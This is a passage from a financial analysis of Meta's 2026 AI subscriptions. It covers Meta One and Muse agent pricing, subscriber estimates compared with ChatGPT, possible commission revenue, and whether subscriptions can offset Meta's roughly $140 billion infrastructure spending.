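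OpenAI also kept the cost down by leaving out its more expensive models. When Go launched worldwide, it offered more use of the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, but customers who wanted more use of the slower reasoning model had to pay for Plus. OpenAI also earns money from adverts, which it said would help it keep ChatGPT available "at free and affordable price points". By late April, according to Fritz AI, American users of both the free version and Go saw adverts. Meta did not need to add adverts to Core because its subscribers already see them on Facebook and Instagram.

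Competition probably also played a part. In March, two months after Go and Google AI Plus reached the US, xAI introduced SuperGrok Lite at $10, a third of the price of its main plan, according to Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026). Three rivals therefore had plans under $20 when Meta announced its own in May, and offering only a $20 plan would have left the cheaper end of the market to them.

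## How many people are paying, and how many might?

Meta has given only one count of Meta One's customers, saying at the full launch on 15 September 2026 that the service had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials. It doesn't appear to have published a newer figure by early December. Rojas (2026), in *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent*, reported in October that Meta hadn't disclosed how many subscribers each plan had.

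### What do the 15 million include?

An average of 3.60 billion people a day used Meta's apps earlier in the year, according to Reuters. Fifteen million is about 0.4% of that. The share of people who pay is probably a good deal smaller.

Meta counted trials along with subscriptions, so someone who tried Instagram Plus for free may count as much as a company that pays $499 a month for Max. It also counted subscriptions rather than people, so a customer with both Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus could appear twice. The total may include everyone who had ever signed up, even those who had cancelled.

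The total of 15 million covers the app plans, the AI plans and the professional plans, and most of it probably came from the app plans. Meta began selling those worldwide in the early summer, while the three test countries it had named for the AI plans have only about 36 million people. If 1% of those people had subscribed, the AI plans would have had 360,000 customers, or 2.4% of the total. The real number could be higher, because Meta may have opened the AI plans to other countries before September. Meta has published nothing to suggest that 15 million people were paying for its chatbot.

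### What the app stores' takings suggest

Outside firms estimate how much people spend in iPhone and Android apps. Rojas reports estimates from two of them, Appfigures and Apptopia, for the week of 9 September.

| App | Average daily spending before | Week of 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $209,000 | $1.2 million | +475% |
| Facebook | $217,000 | $528,000 | +143% |

The two firms' results are identical to the dollar, although Rojas says one compared that week with the week before and the other with the previous eight weeks. Rojas probably credited a single estimate to both firms. Rojas also says the jump came after the mid-September launch, but the week of 9 September began six days before the launch. Meta had probably opened the plans to many more people shortly before announcing them.

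The estimates allow a rough check on Meta's count. The two apps took in about $22 million in the 30 days to 15 September, assuming revenue stayed at the old level for 23 days and at the new level for seven. If all of that came from people paying $3.99, the lowest American price for a plan on either app, it would cover 5.5 million subscriptions.

The estimate of 5.5 million paying customers could be too low, because Meta charges less in some countries and the estimates leave out WhatsApp and possibly the commission that Apple and Google keep. It could just as well be too high, because some customers bought more expensive plans and some of the money was for other things, such as Meta Verified. Still, reaching 15 million paying customers would take generous assumptions, so trials probably made up a large part of Meta's figure.

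Americans accounted for 32% of the spending on Instagram and 39% on Facebook that week, roughly ten percentage points more than usual. Rojas concludes that Americans are more likely to subscribe than other people. That may be true, but Americans also pay more for the same plan, and one American with Instagram Plus brings in about as much as two Japanese subscribers. The figures are better evidence that Americans could already buy at least some of the plans.

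A good first week is also weak evidence of how many customers will stay. Monthly subscribers pay when they join and again a month later unless they cancel, so spending in October and November would show how many had kept their plans. Rojas's article was published on 20 October but still used the September figures.

### How many people pay for ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is the best comparison, because OpenAI has sold subscriptions for longer than most rivals and publishes some numbers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published three months before Meta announced its plans in May, reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers. ChatGPT already had about 35 million paying subscribers in July 2025, according to *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), a blog post that credits the figure to the news site The Information. When Meta announced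 its plans, The Next Web wrote that ChatGPT had reportedly reached around 15 million paying subscribers, a figure that was badly out of date.

OpenAI's latest figures for ChatGPT, given at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, are more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

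| Date | Paying subscribers | Weekly users | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over 50 million consumers | Over 900 million | About 5.6% |
| February 2026, with business users | Over 59 million | Over 900 million | About 6.6% |
| December 2026, with business plans | Over 100 million | About 1.2 billion | About 8.3% |

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that the new figure includes business plans and the February figure did not. OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February, which brings that month's total to 59 million. Growth since then was therefore closer to 70%, not the doubling that many headlines reported. This comparison is approximate, because OpenAI hasn't said how it counts business seats or whether the new total includes accounts for schools and universities.

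About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users therefore has a paid account, if each subscription belongs to one active user. The share who pay for themselves must be lower, since employers pay for some accounts. For example, if business customers had doubled to 18 million, about 82 million consumer subscribers would be left, or 6.8% of weekly users.

No comparable rate is available for Meta's other rivals. Google hadn't disclosed how many people subscribe to Gemini as of May, according to The Next Web, and Faisal wrote in December that no competitor had reported a paying audience as large as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT is an optimistic benchmark because it is the most successful paid chatbot, and a typical one may convert far fewer of its users.

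### How much difference does an $8 price make?

OpenAI expected most of its growth in 2026 to come from ChatGPT Go, which costs almost the same as Meta One Core. Forecasts from the start of the year, obtained by The Information, showed Go growing about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers by the end of the year and the $20 Plus plan shrinking by 80% to about 9 million. A small number of Pro customers would bring the total to 122 million.

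On these figures, Go started the year with about 3 million subscribers and Plus with about 45 million. Even if everyone who left Plus moved to Go, at least 73 million of Go's new subscribers would have to come from outside Plus. OpenAI clearly believed that many people who wouldn't pay $20 for a chatbot would pay $8, or around $5 in countries such as India.

The forecast now looks too optimistic. It was for 122 million consumer subscribers alone, but with four weeks left in the year, OpenAI reported just over 100 million subscribers including businesses. It hasn't published subscriber numbers by plan, so it is unclear how many people switched from Plus to a cheaper plan. But subscriptions grew quickly in the year OpenAI began selling Go worldwide, and the lower price very likely helped.

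This is encouraging for Meta, but Go was a cheaper way to get more of a product that hundreds of millions of people already used every week, many of them for work or study. Meta's price is right for the same kind of customer, though the company first has to find out how many it has among its users.

### How many people use Meta AI on purpose?

EMARKETER, a market research company, found in a survey that nine in ten American internet users had heard of Meta AI, but only 28.3% had tried it. That rate of use is low for an assistant that Meta has placed in the search bars of apps many Americans open every day.

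The survey may understate use, because people who got an answer from Meta AI while searching Instagram may not have realised what it was or remembered it. But people who don't remember using a chatbot are unlikely to pay for it. The result also applies only to the United States, whereas people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, which is more popular in countries such as India and Brazil than there.

In the survey, 28 in every 100 internet users had tried Meta AI. If they subscribed at ChatGPT's latest rate of one in twelve, a little over two in every 100 internet users would pay. Even that is too high, because OpenAI's rate is a share of people who use ChatGPT every week, and many of the 28 may have tried Meta AI once and never gone back.

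The same problem affects estimates based on Meta AI's billion monthly users. The Next Web calculated what Meta would earn if 5% of them, or 50 million people, subscribed, but warned that such rates were speculative. It chose 5% even though it believed ChatGPT had only 15 million subscribers. That rate is close to ChatGPT's 5.6% in February, but the two aren't directly comparable because ChatGPT's is a share of weekly users. A monthly count also includes many people who used the service only once that month and would be missing from a given week's count.

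| Share of Meta AI's billion monthly users who subscribe | Subscribers |
|---|---|
| 0.4%, the same as Meta One's share of daily app users | 4 million |
| 1% | 10 million |
| 5%, The Next Web's example | 50 million |
| 8.3%, ChatGPT's latest share of weekly users | 83 million |

The lower half of this table shows what Meta could achieve if people came to treat its assistant as they treat ChatGPT. The upper half seems much more likely for the next year or so. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for three years when it reported 50 million subscriptions.

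### Will people pay because Meta is everywhere?

Meta's main advantage is that its potential customers already have its apps on their phones, and usually a payment card registered with Apple or Google. Someone who has used up the day's free images on Instagram can subscribe within a minute, without downloading anything or opening a new account. The Next Web described a similar bet, that people who already spend their time in these apps may pay for a subscription that costs a fraction of the price of a separate AI product.

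Meta can also advertise the plans to billions of people at little cost, so even a tiny response rate can bring in many subscribers. The best evidence that this works is that spending on Instagram rose to almost six times its earlier level within about a week in September. Rojas points to Snapchat+, a paid version of the messaging app Snapchat, as an earlier case of people paying for extras in a social app they could use for free.

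The Next Web noted that Meta's chatbot is part of its social media apps rather than a separate tool for getting work done, and that people may be less willing to pay for features they associate with free platforms. EMARKETER also questioned whether Meta could convince consumers that the assistant is worth paying for.

Whether people pay when they reach a limit probably depends more on what they are doing than on which app they are using. A student who is halfway through revising for an exam when ChatGPT stops accepting files has a reason to pay that evening, while someone turning a photo of their dog into an astronaut can do something else. Meta charges for images and video, which people often make for fun, and most of the billion people who use Meta AI may never reach a limit.

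People who use a chatbot for serious work are the most likely to be paying another company for one already. OpenAI said in early 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. This comparison probably misses most use of Meta AI, which happens inside WhatsApp and Instagram, but it does show where people go when they open an app specifically to use a chatbot. Meta would have to persuade many of them to switch or to pay for a second subscription.

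Meta's reach is therefore a good reason to expect millions of subscribers to the app plans, which improve things people already do on Instagram and WhatsApp every day, but a weaker reason to expect people to pay for the AI. Meta could win them over by making an assistant they would miss, but the survey suggests most Americans haven't yet tried Meta's AI.

### The angry replies in September

Combs (2026), in *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri*, reported a damning response on social media to a post in which Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One. The horror author Joe Hill replied on Meta's Threads app, asking whether Meta could pay him instead and provide "no AI at all". TechRadar's *Can we work out a deal where you pay ME* used the joke to suggest that people might rather pay to make Meta's AI go away.

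Replies like these are very weak evidence of how many people will subscribe, because people who dislike an announcement have more reason to reply to it than people who buy WhatsApp Plus for the extra pinned chats do. A thousand angry replies would come from fewer than one in three million of Meta's daily users. Even if 99% of those daily users hated the idea, the remaining 1% would be 36 million people, more than twice the number of subscriptions and trials Meta has reported.

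Hill also objected to the AI rather than the price. Some users would like less of Meta AI in their apps, but no Meta One plan lets them remove it. It would take a proper survey to find out how many users want this and whether any would pay for it.

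## How does the Muse agent change Meta's plans for charging?

Meta released Muse, its personal AI agent, a week before the full launch of Meta One. Most people can use Muse for free. Meta plans to charge shops a commission when Muse helps make a sale, and it already sells heavy users a subscription that is separate from Meta One.

### What can Muse do that Meta AI can't?

A chatbot can advise someone on how to lower an internet bill, while Muse can open the provider's website, fill in the forms and negotiate. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent has its own virtual computer and browser in Meta's data centres, so it can keep working after the person closes the app. It can also act on things it remembers, for example by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

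Muse asks for permission before it sends an email or buys anything. A second AI agent, called Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse pays through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates single-use card numbers.

Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. It makes no such promise about Meta AI, even to people who pay for Premium, so in this respect free Muse users get more privacy than paying Meta AI users. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* also reports that Muse contains no adverts.

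### When and where did it launch?

Meta launched Muse in the United States on Tuesday, 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) covered the announcement that day, and Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) gives the same date. On 21 October, Zuckerberg described the agent's first "month and a half", which also points to early September. Veiga wrote in October that the launch was in August, which is probably a mistake.

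People can use Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It has since reached Canada, and Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported in the autumn that Muse was available in four countries, while Indians were still on a waiting list. Meta also planned to bring Muse to its smart glasses in November.

### Ten million accounts in six weeks

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. Osmonbekov reported this as a quarter of users using Muse daily, which is a stronger claim, because the daily figure would also be 25% if everyone used Muse once every four days.

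Zuckerberg also said this was more than twice the starting level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. He must have been comparing how often people came back, because Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023.

Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company expected.

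These are good early figures, but they come from enthusiasts in two rich countries. The $200 is an average per purchase, so a few flights or televisions could raise it a lot. Zuckerberg also didn't say how often people bought something. If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million, but the total could be much higher if they shopped often, or lower if many only compared prices.

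### Who is supposed to pay?

Zuckerberg described several sources of income on the call:

- Businesses will pay a fee on the sales that Muse helps them make.
- People who want the most advanced models or a larger allowance will subscribe.
- Business owners can subscribe for extra features that help them grow, and companies can subscribe so that their staff can use Muse at work.
- Users who want more relevant posts and adverts can choose to connect Muse to Meta's other apps, which would help the advertising business.

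The business subscriptions overlap with Meta One's professional plans, although Muse works for the owner, while Meta Business Agent talks to the owner's customers.

Meta hasn't started charging the sales fee. In early October it was still considering fees and subscriptions for small businesses, according to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* (2026). Three weeks later Zuckerberg said Meta planned to charge both, but was only starting to work on the plan.

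A shop has no reason to pay Meta if Muse visits its website and pays by card like any other customer, so Meta needs an agreement with the shop first. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing a standard with partners including Shopify and Walmart, called the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let customers' agents deal directly with shops' agents. Susan Li expects adoption to be "uneven" because some businesses worry about losing their direct relationship with customers.

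### What would a commission bring in?

Meta hasn't published a commission rate, so this example assumes 3%. Someone asks Muse to find a coffee machine, approves the choice and pays $200. The shop owes Meta $6 and keeps $194, before card fees and its other costs. The customer pays nothing extra unless the shop raises its prices to cover the fee.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn "several hundreds of dollars" a year from each American. He clarified later in the call that this figure was for people who already use Muse. The next table uses $300 as an example and shows how many $200 orders Meta would need to earn that much at different rates.

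| Assumed commission | Meta's income from a $200 order | Orders a year to earn $300 | Customer's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | 150 | $30,000 |
| 3% | $6 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $20 | 15 | $3,000 |

At 3%, a customer would have to place about one $200 order a week. Some families might spend that much through Muse if it booked their holidays and bought their groceries, but most people would have to change their habits a lot. Zuckerberg's expectation is much easier to believe at 10%, although shops that earn only a few cents on each dollar of sales couldn't afford that rate.

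A subscription brings in money faster. Someone who pays $20 a month is worth $240 a year, the same as a 3% commission on 40 of those $200 orders. But Meta can also earn commissions from people who would never subscribe.

Commissions would give Meta a conflict of interest too. If only some shops pay, Meta would earn more when Muse chooses one of them, even if another shop is cheaper. Osmonbekov points out that Meta would have greater influence over which sellers people discover. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether commissions will affect what Muse recommends. Customers have to approve a purchase, but may not know which offers Muse left out.

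### Is a Muse subscription on sale?

Muse is free up to a limit, and paid plans start at $20 a month. eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing* quotes the free limit from Zuckerberg's launch-day post. Owen's *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (2026) gives the paid limits, citing the news site TechCrunch.

| Monthly price | Weekly allowance | Compared with free |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 million tokens | – |
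| $20 | 500 million tokens | 5 times as much |
| $100 | 3 billion tokens | 30 times as much |

Unlike Core and Premium, Muse has a specific token allowance, which is weekly rather than monthly. But few people know how many tokens an errand takes. An agent uses far more than a chatbot because it has to read each web page, decide what to do and then read the result. If a typical errand took 2 million tokens, a figure invented for illustration, a free user could run 50 a week and a $20 subscriber could run 250. Most people don't have 50 errands a week, but someone who asks Muse to watch hundreds of flight prices around the clock might reach the limit.

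Subscribers get a larger allowance, and since 12 November Muse has also been able to phone US businesses for them to make a reservation, schedule an appointment or wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Canadians can't use this feature (Qureshi, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*). It may also disappoint some Americans, since Owen relays a warning from TechCrunch that many businesses hang up on AI callers.

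Paying customers are also the first to get Muse Wonder, a more powerful model, in the Muse app, according to The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026). So Meta does charge for a better model, but through Muse rather than Meta One.

### Does Meta One include more Muse?

No Meta One plan appears to raise Muse's limits. Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium don't mention the agent. When Meta introduced Muse, it promised "subscription plans" but didn't connect them to Meta One, which it was about to launch in full.

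Someone who wants more of both therefore seems to need two subscriptions. With the cheapest Muse plan, the monthly total would be $27.99 for Core or $39.99 for Premium. This falls far short of Naomi Gleit's hope in May that Meta One would become the one place for Meta's subscriptions.

The plans have such similar names that it is easy to buy the wrong one. Free Press Journal calls the paid Muse plans Power and Max, and reports unconfirmed Indian prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees. Meta One Max is a separate $499 plan for businesses and creators. Muse Code, Meta's tool for programmers, also has plans called Power and Maximum.

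### How do OpenAI's Dots compare?

OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, in the same month as Muse. They were initially available only with ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI added them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December at no extra cost.

Dots do much the same work as Muse. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

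| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Up to 100 million tokens a week | None listed |
| What $20 a month buys | A larger Muse allowance and extra features | Dots and everything else in ChatGPT Plus |
| Where | Four countries in the autumn | Worldwide |
| Purchases | User approves, payment through Link | User approves through ChatGPT Wallet, in the US |

Muse is the obvious choice for people who want to try an agent and live in a country where it is available, because they can try it for free. OpenAI offers more to people ready to spend $20, because one subscription covers both the agent and the chatbot, while Meta charges separately for each.

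The two companies also limit their costs differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that OpenAI had started with Pro subscribers partly because Dots need a lot of computing. OpenAI then made Dots available on a cheaper plan as its models became more efficient, so everyone who uses a personal Dot pays OpenAI something. Meta began with free users and hopes shops will later cover much of the cost. This can reach more people quickly, but it depends on fees Meta doesn't yet collect.

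### A side product, or a reason to subscribe?

Muse could turn the paid chatbot into a side product. PYMNTS's *Meta Puts All Its AI Eggs in the Muse Basket* (2026) called the agent the new centrepiece of Meta's AI ambitions. When Zuckerberg explained in October how Meta would make money from its agent, he didn't mention Meta One. Premium is the Meta One plan most at risk, because it costs one cent less than the cheapest Muse subscription. For almost the same price, a customer can get either more pictures and videos or an agent that can do tasks such as phoning the dentist. Core is safer, since many people will buy it for the extras on Instagram and WhatsApp.

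But Zuckerberg said use of Meta AI per person had more than doubled since April, when Meta began introducing its new models. Most of the world can't use Muse yet, so Meta One is the only AI subscription from Meta that many people could buy.

Agents could instead give people the reason to pay that Meta's chatbot has lacked. Few people need to make 40 pictures, but someone whose agent stops halfway through booking a family holiday may well pay $20 to finish the job. An agent with information about a person's calendar, email and shopping habits is also harder to replace than a chatbot. Zuckerberg said people seemed more likely to keep using Muse the longer they had it, though after six weeks that is only an early sign.

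So far there is no public evidence that many people are paying. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) questioned in September whether they would, and whether they would trust the agent. Meta doesn't appear to have published a subscriber count since. If one in twelve of the 10 million account holders paid $20 a month, matching the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay, Meta would earn about $17 million a month. If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order a month, a 3% commission would bring in $15 million. Both estimates assume generous numbers, but they suggest that subscriptions could bring in as much as commissions at first.

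The two sources of income also conflict. A low free limit would push more people to subscribe but stop others from shopping. The generous free allowance suggests that Meta currently cares more about getting people to use Muse than about selling subscriptions.

For now, the first reading fits Meta One better. Muse gives people a stronger reason to pay Meta, but they pay for it through a different subscription. Meta could change this by adding a larger Muse allowance to Premium, much as OpenAI added Dots to ChatGPT Plus. Premium subscribers could then do something that free users can't, and Meta would no longer have two $20 subscriptions competing for the same customers.

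## Can subscriptions pay for Meta's AI infrastructure?

Subscriptions currently bring in far too little to pay for Meta's AI infrastructure. If all 15 million subscriptions and trials were paid Core subscriptions, Meta would collect about $1.4 billion a year. It expects to spend roughly a hundred times that on servers, data centres and networks in 2026 alone. Analysts who like the subscription business expect it to grow a lot, but even the revenue they forecast would cover only part of this spending.

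### How much is Meta spending?

At the start of 2026, Meta planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. It raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion in April, then raised only the lower end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that analysts expected about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. The calculations below use $140 billion because it is also the middle of Meta's latest range.

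The next table uses Meta's (2026) accounts for the first half of the year and, for the third quarter, EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) and *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The third-quarter figure for cash from operations is the sum of the other two.

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
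| April to June | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| July to September | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's operations brought in about the same cash each quarter, but free cash flow turned negative because spending on equipment rose about 75% from the first quarter to the third.

The last quarter should be even more expensive. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion by the end of December to stay within its own forecast range. The Christmas season brings in more advertising money, but probably not enough to cover that spending.

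Meta can afford this spending for now. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter and bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call, says Meta ended September with $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. Meta is also creating non-voting shares, which it could sell to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, but it has announced no plan to do so.

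### What did the job cuts save?

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, the same month it announced the AI plans. According to The Next Web, Zuckerberg described the layoffs as moving money from people to computing. Veiga reports that the company had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier.

Meta paid $1.18 billion in severance, or nearly $150,000 for each job it cut. It hasn't said how much the cuts will save. If each job had cost a hypothetical $400,000 a year in pay and other expenses, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year. That would pay for about eight days of capital expenditure at the third quarter's pace, while the $1.4 billion from 15 million Core subscribers would pay for less than four days.

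Neither amount comes close to covering the spending, but both help pay for it. Meta also expects the annual loss at Reality Labs to shrink to about $15 billion next year. The division lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, so compared with that pace, Meta would save a little over $2 billion a year, again more than 15 million Core subscribers would bring in.

### Why isn't "other revenue" the same as subscription income?

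The closest figure to subscription revenue in Meta's accounts is other revenue from its apps. It was $1.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.1 billion in the third, 59% more than a year earlier. But it also includes WhatsApp's paid messages, which could account for most of the growth, and the older Meta Verified subscriptions.

The full launch also came too late to affect the third quarter much. Rojas calculates from app store estimates that daily spending on Instagram and Facebook rose by about $1.3 million in the week of 9 September. If spending stayed at that level until the end of the month, the increase added about $29 million, less than 3% of other revenue for the quarter. The app plans had been on sale since early summer, so subscriptions probably contributed more than that.

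The fourth quarter will be even harder to interpret because on 1 October, two weeks after the full launch of Meta One, Meta began charging companies for many of their ordinary WhatsApp replies. If other revenue jumps that quarter, the cause could be subscriptions, message fees or both.

Meta's other revenue totaled about $3.0 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of it came from subscriptions, it would equal only 3.5% of Meta's capital expenditure in the same period.

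### How many subscribers would Meta need?

The Next Web gives an example in which 5% of Meta AI's billion monthly users subscribe. Meta would earn about $4.8 billion a year if they all chose the $7.99 plan, and about $12 billion if they all chose the $19.99 plan. It would have 50 million subscribers, half as many as ChatGPT has now.

Meta doesn't keep all of that money, because Apple and Google take a commission on subscriptions sold through their app stores. Apple's standard rate has long been 30% in a subscriber's first year and 15% after that, while Google's has been 15%. Both have changed their terms in some countries under pressure from courts and regulators, so Meta may pay less there. The commission matters to Meta, whose ad-free subscription in the UK is 25% cheaper on the web than in the apps.

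| Customers | Yearly revenue | After 15% commission | After 30% commission | Revenue before commission as a share of $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million on Core | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | 1.0% |
| 50 million on Core | $4.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 3.4% |
| 50 million on Premium | $12.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 8.6% |

The first row is generous, since the 15 million includes free trials and cheaper app plans.

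To match $140 billion from Premium alone, Meta would need about 584 million subscribers before commission, 687 million with a 15% commission, or 834 million with a 30% commission. Even the lowest figure is almost six times the number of paying ChatGPT customers and about 16% of everyone who uses a Meta app on an average day. From Core alone, Meta would need 1.46 billion subscribers before commission, which is more people than use Meta AI in a month.

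Meta is probably paying its highest commission rate now. Apple's standard rate is 30% in a subscriber's first year and 15% after that, and Meta One is only months old, so every iPhone subscriber would still be at the 30% rate. Meta would keep $5.59 of a $7.99 payment at 30% and $6.79 at 15%. Selling more plans on the web would reduce these commissions, and Meta has been working on that.

### Should one year's subscriptions cover one year's spending?

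The comparison with $140 billion is harsh because Meta will use what it buys in 2026 for several years. In the first half of the year, Meta spent $50.9 billion on equipment and buildings but recorded only $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortization.

If everything Meta buys this year lasts five years, the cost is $28 billion a year, which about 117 million Premium subscribers could cover before commission. That number is no longer absurd, but it is still higher than the number of people paying for ChatGPT.

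But Meta plans to keep spending. If it spends another $140 billion next year, the yearly cost doubles to $56 billion and it needs 233 million subscribers. After five years of the same spending, the yearly cost reaches $140 billion and Meta again needs 584 million. Spreading the cost gives subscriptions time to grow, but it reduces the number Meta eventually needs only if spending later falls. A quick fall seems unlikely, because Zuckerberg has pledged at least $600 billion for AI infrastructure over several years, according to The Next Web.

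The timing of the cash is a separate problem. Revenue from someone who subscribes in 2029 can help justify buying a server today, but it will arrive too late to help pay the supplier this winter.

Meta's AI costs also go beyond capital expenditure. It rents computing from other companies, including through a $27 billion deal with the cloud provider Nebius. At the start of the year, Meta (2026) said most of the growth in its 2026 expenses would come from infrastructure, including outside cloud services and depreciation. In October, Susan Li added the cost of buying AI tokens from other companies to that list.

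### Subscribers cost money too

If Meta pays $3 of Premium's $19.99 monthly price in commission and another $3 in running costs such as computing, it keeps $13.99. In the five-year example, it would then need about 167 million subscribers instead of 117 million. The $3 for running costs is a guess, and heavy users could cost far more.

Popular AI plans would also require more machines. Meta would need extra computing to let 50 million people make many more videos, so some of the subscription money would go on serving subscribers rather than on the data centres Meta has already built.

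The app plans don't have this problem. Evercore, an investment bank, expects them to turn about 70% of their revenue into operating profit, according to TMGM's *Evercore Reiterates Outperform Rating on Meta, Sees Strong Potential in Subscription Business*.

### Advertising is still the bigger prize

Meta doesn't need subscribers to cover the full cost of its computers, because it also uses the computers to choose which posts and adverts to show. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, or about $252 billion a year at that pace. If better choices raised this by 1%, the increase would be worth $2.5 billion a year, which is more than 15 million Core subscriptions would bring in. A 2% increase would be worth slightly more than 50 million Core subscriptions, and Meta wouldn't have to give Apple or Google a share of most of it.

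Advertising revenue was about $13 billion, or 26%, higher than in the same quarter of 2025. By comparison, 50 million Premium subscribers would pay $12 billion in a whole year.

AI doesn't account for all of this. Meta also had more users and showed more adverts, and Li said the economy was stronger than a year earlier. But Li attributed part of the rise in prices to better advertising performance, and reported that one improvement to recommendations had increased the time people spent watching Instagram Reels by more than 4%. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta had not yet found a limit to how much computing its main business could use.

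So the best case for the spending rests on advertising, and subscriptions earn something extra from the same investment. Zuckerberg similarly argued that because training a model is a large fixed cost, Meta wants to sell as much use of a good one as it profitably can. Besides subscriptions, it is selling access to software developers and other companies.

Meta could also rent out its computers directly. BNP Paribas, a French bank, met Meta's managers and reported that they would rather sell AI services, because these earn more than raw computing power. According to Zhitong Finance's *France and Pakistan* (a mistranslation of the bank's name), the managers would offer cloud capacity only if Meta's own demand fell short. Renting out spare computers would limit Meta's losses if it built too much, though other companies might have spare computers to rent out at the same time.

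### What do analysts expect?

Several banks have published forecasts for Meta's subscriptions. Rojas reports those of BNP Paribas and Truist, an American bank.

| Bank | What it covers | Forecast yearly revenue | Share of $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore | App plans | $5 billion to $10 billion by 2028 | 4% to 7% |
| BNP Paribas | Meta's subscription push | $13.5 billion by 2028 | 10% |
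| Truist | Subscriptions for the social apps and Meta AI | $20 billion by 2030 | 14% |

These would be large businesses by most companies' standards, but they would need many more customers than Meta has reported. Truist assumes 360 million paid subscribers, according to Asianet Newsable. That is 24 times Meta's count of subscriptions and trials, and about a tenth of the number of people who use its apps each day.

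Truist's forecast of $20 billion a year from 360 million subscribers works out at only $4.63 a month each. If they all paid the American price for Core, Meta would earn about $35 billion a year. Truist must therefore expect most customers to buy a cheaper app plan or to pay much less outside the United States. The forecast depends more on huge numbers of people paying a little than on keen chatbot users paying $20.

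Evercore expects 2% to 4% of users to buy the app plans within two to three years. If that means 2% to 4% of daily users, each customer would pay about $5.80 a month on average. No single app plan costs that much in the United States, and Meta charges less in some other countries. The forecast seems a little high unless many people buy two plans.

The first app store figures are far below all three forecasts. Rojas calculates that the September increase would be worth about $475 million over a year. BNP Paribas expects 28 times as much by 2028. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the $475 million leaves out WhatsApp and may miss web purchases. But Rojas also assumes that everyone who subscribed in that first week will stay.

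Invezz (2026) describes two ways that Truist's forecast could fail. First, too few users might subscribe, or subscribers might cancel quickly. Second, computing costs might rise faster than Meta can raise its prices. The second risk applies mainly to the AI plans.

Muse is a separate source of subscription income. According to the headline of Insider Monkey's *Meta’s (META) Muse Math*, 10 million paying users could bring in $2.4 billion a year, which is correct at $20 a month. But only about 10 million people had set up Muse by October, so nearly all of them would have to pay.

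### Would a tenfold gain in efficiency change the sums?

Zuckerberg said in October that Muse could be very profitable within several years if Meta achieves the tenfold gain in computing efficiency it expects within a year and costs keep falling quickly after that.

A tenfold drop in computing costs would greatly increase the profit on each customer. Say a Muse subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $15 worth of computing. After a 15% commission, Meta has $2 left. If the same work costs $1.50, Meta has $15.50 left. A free user who costs $3 a month would instead cost 30 cents, which an occasional shop commission could cover.

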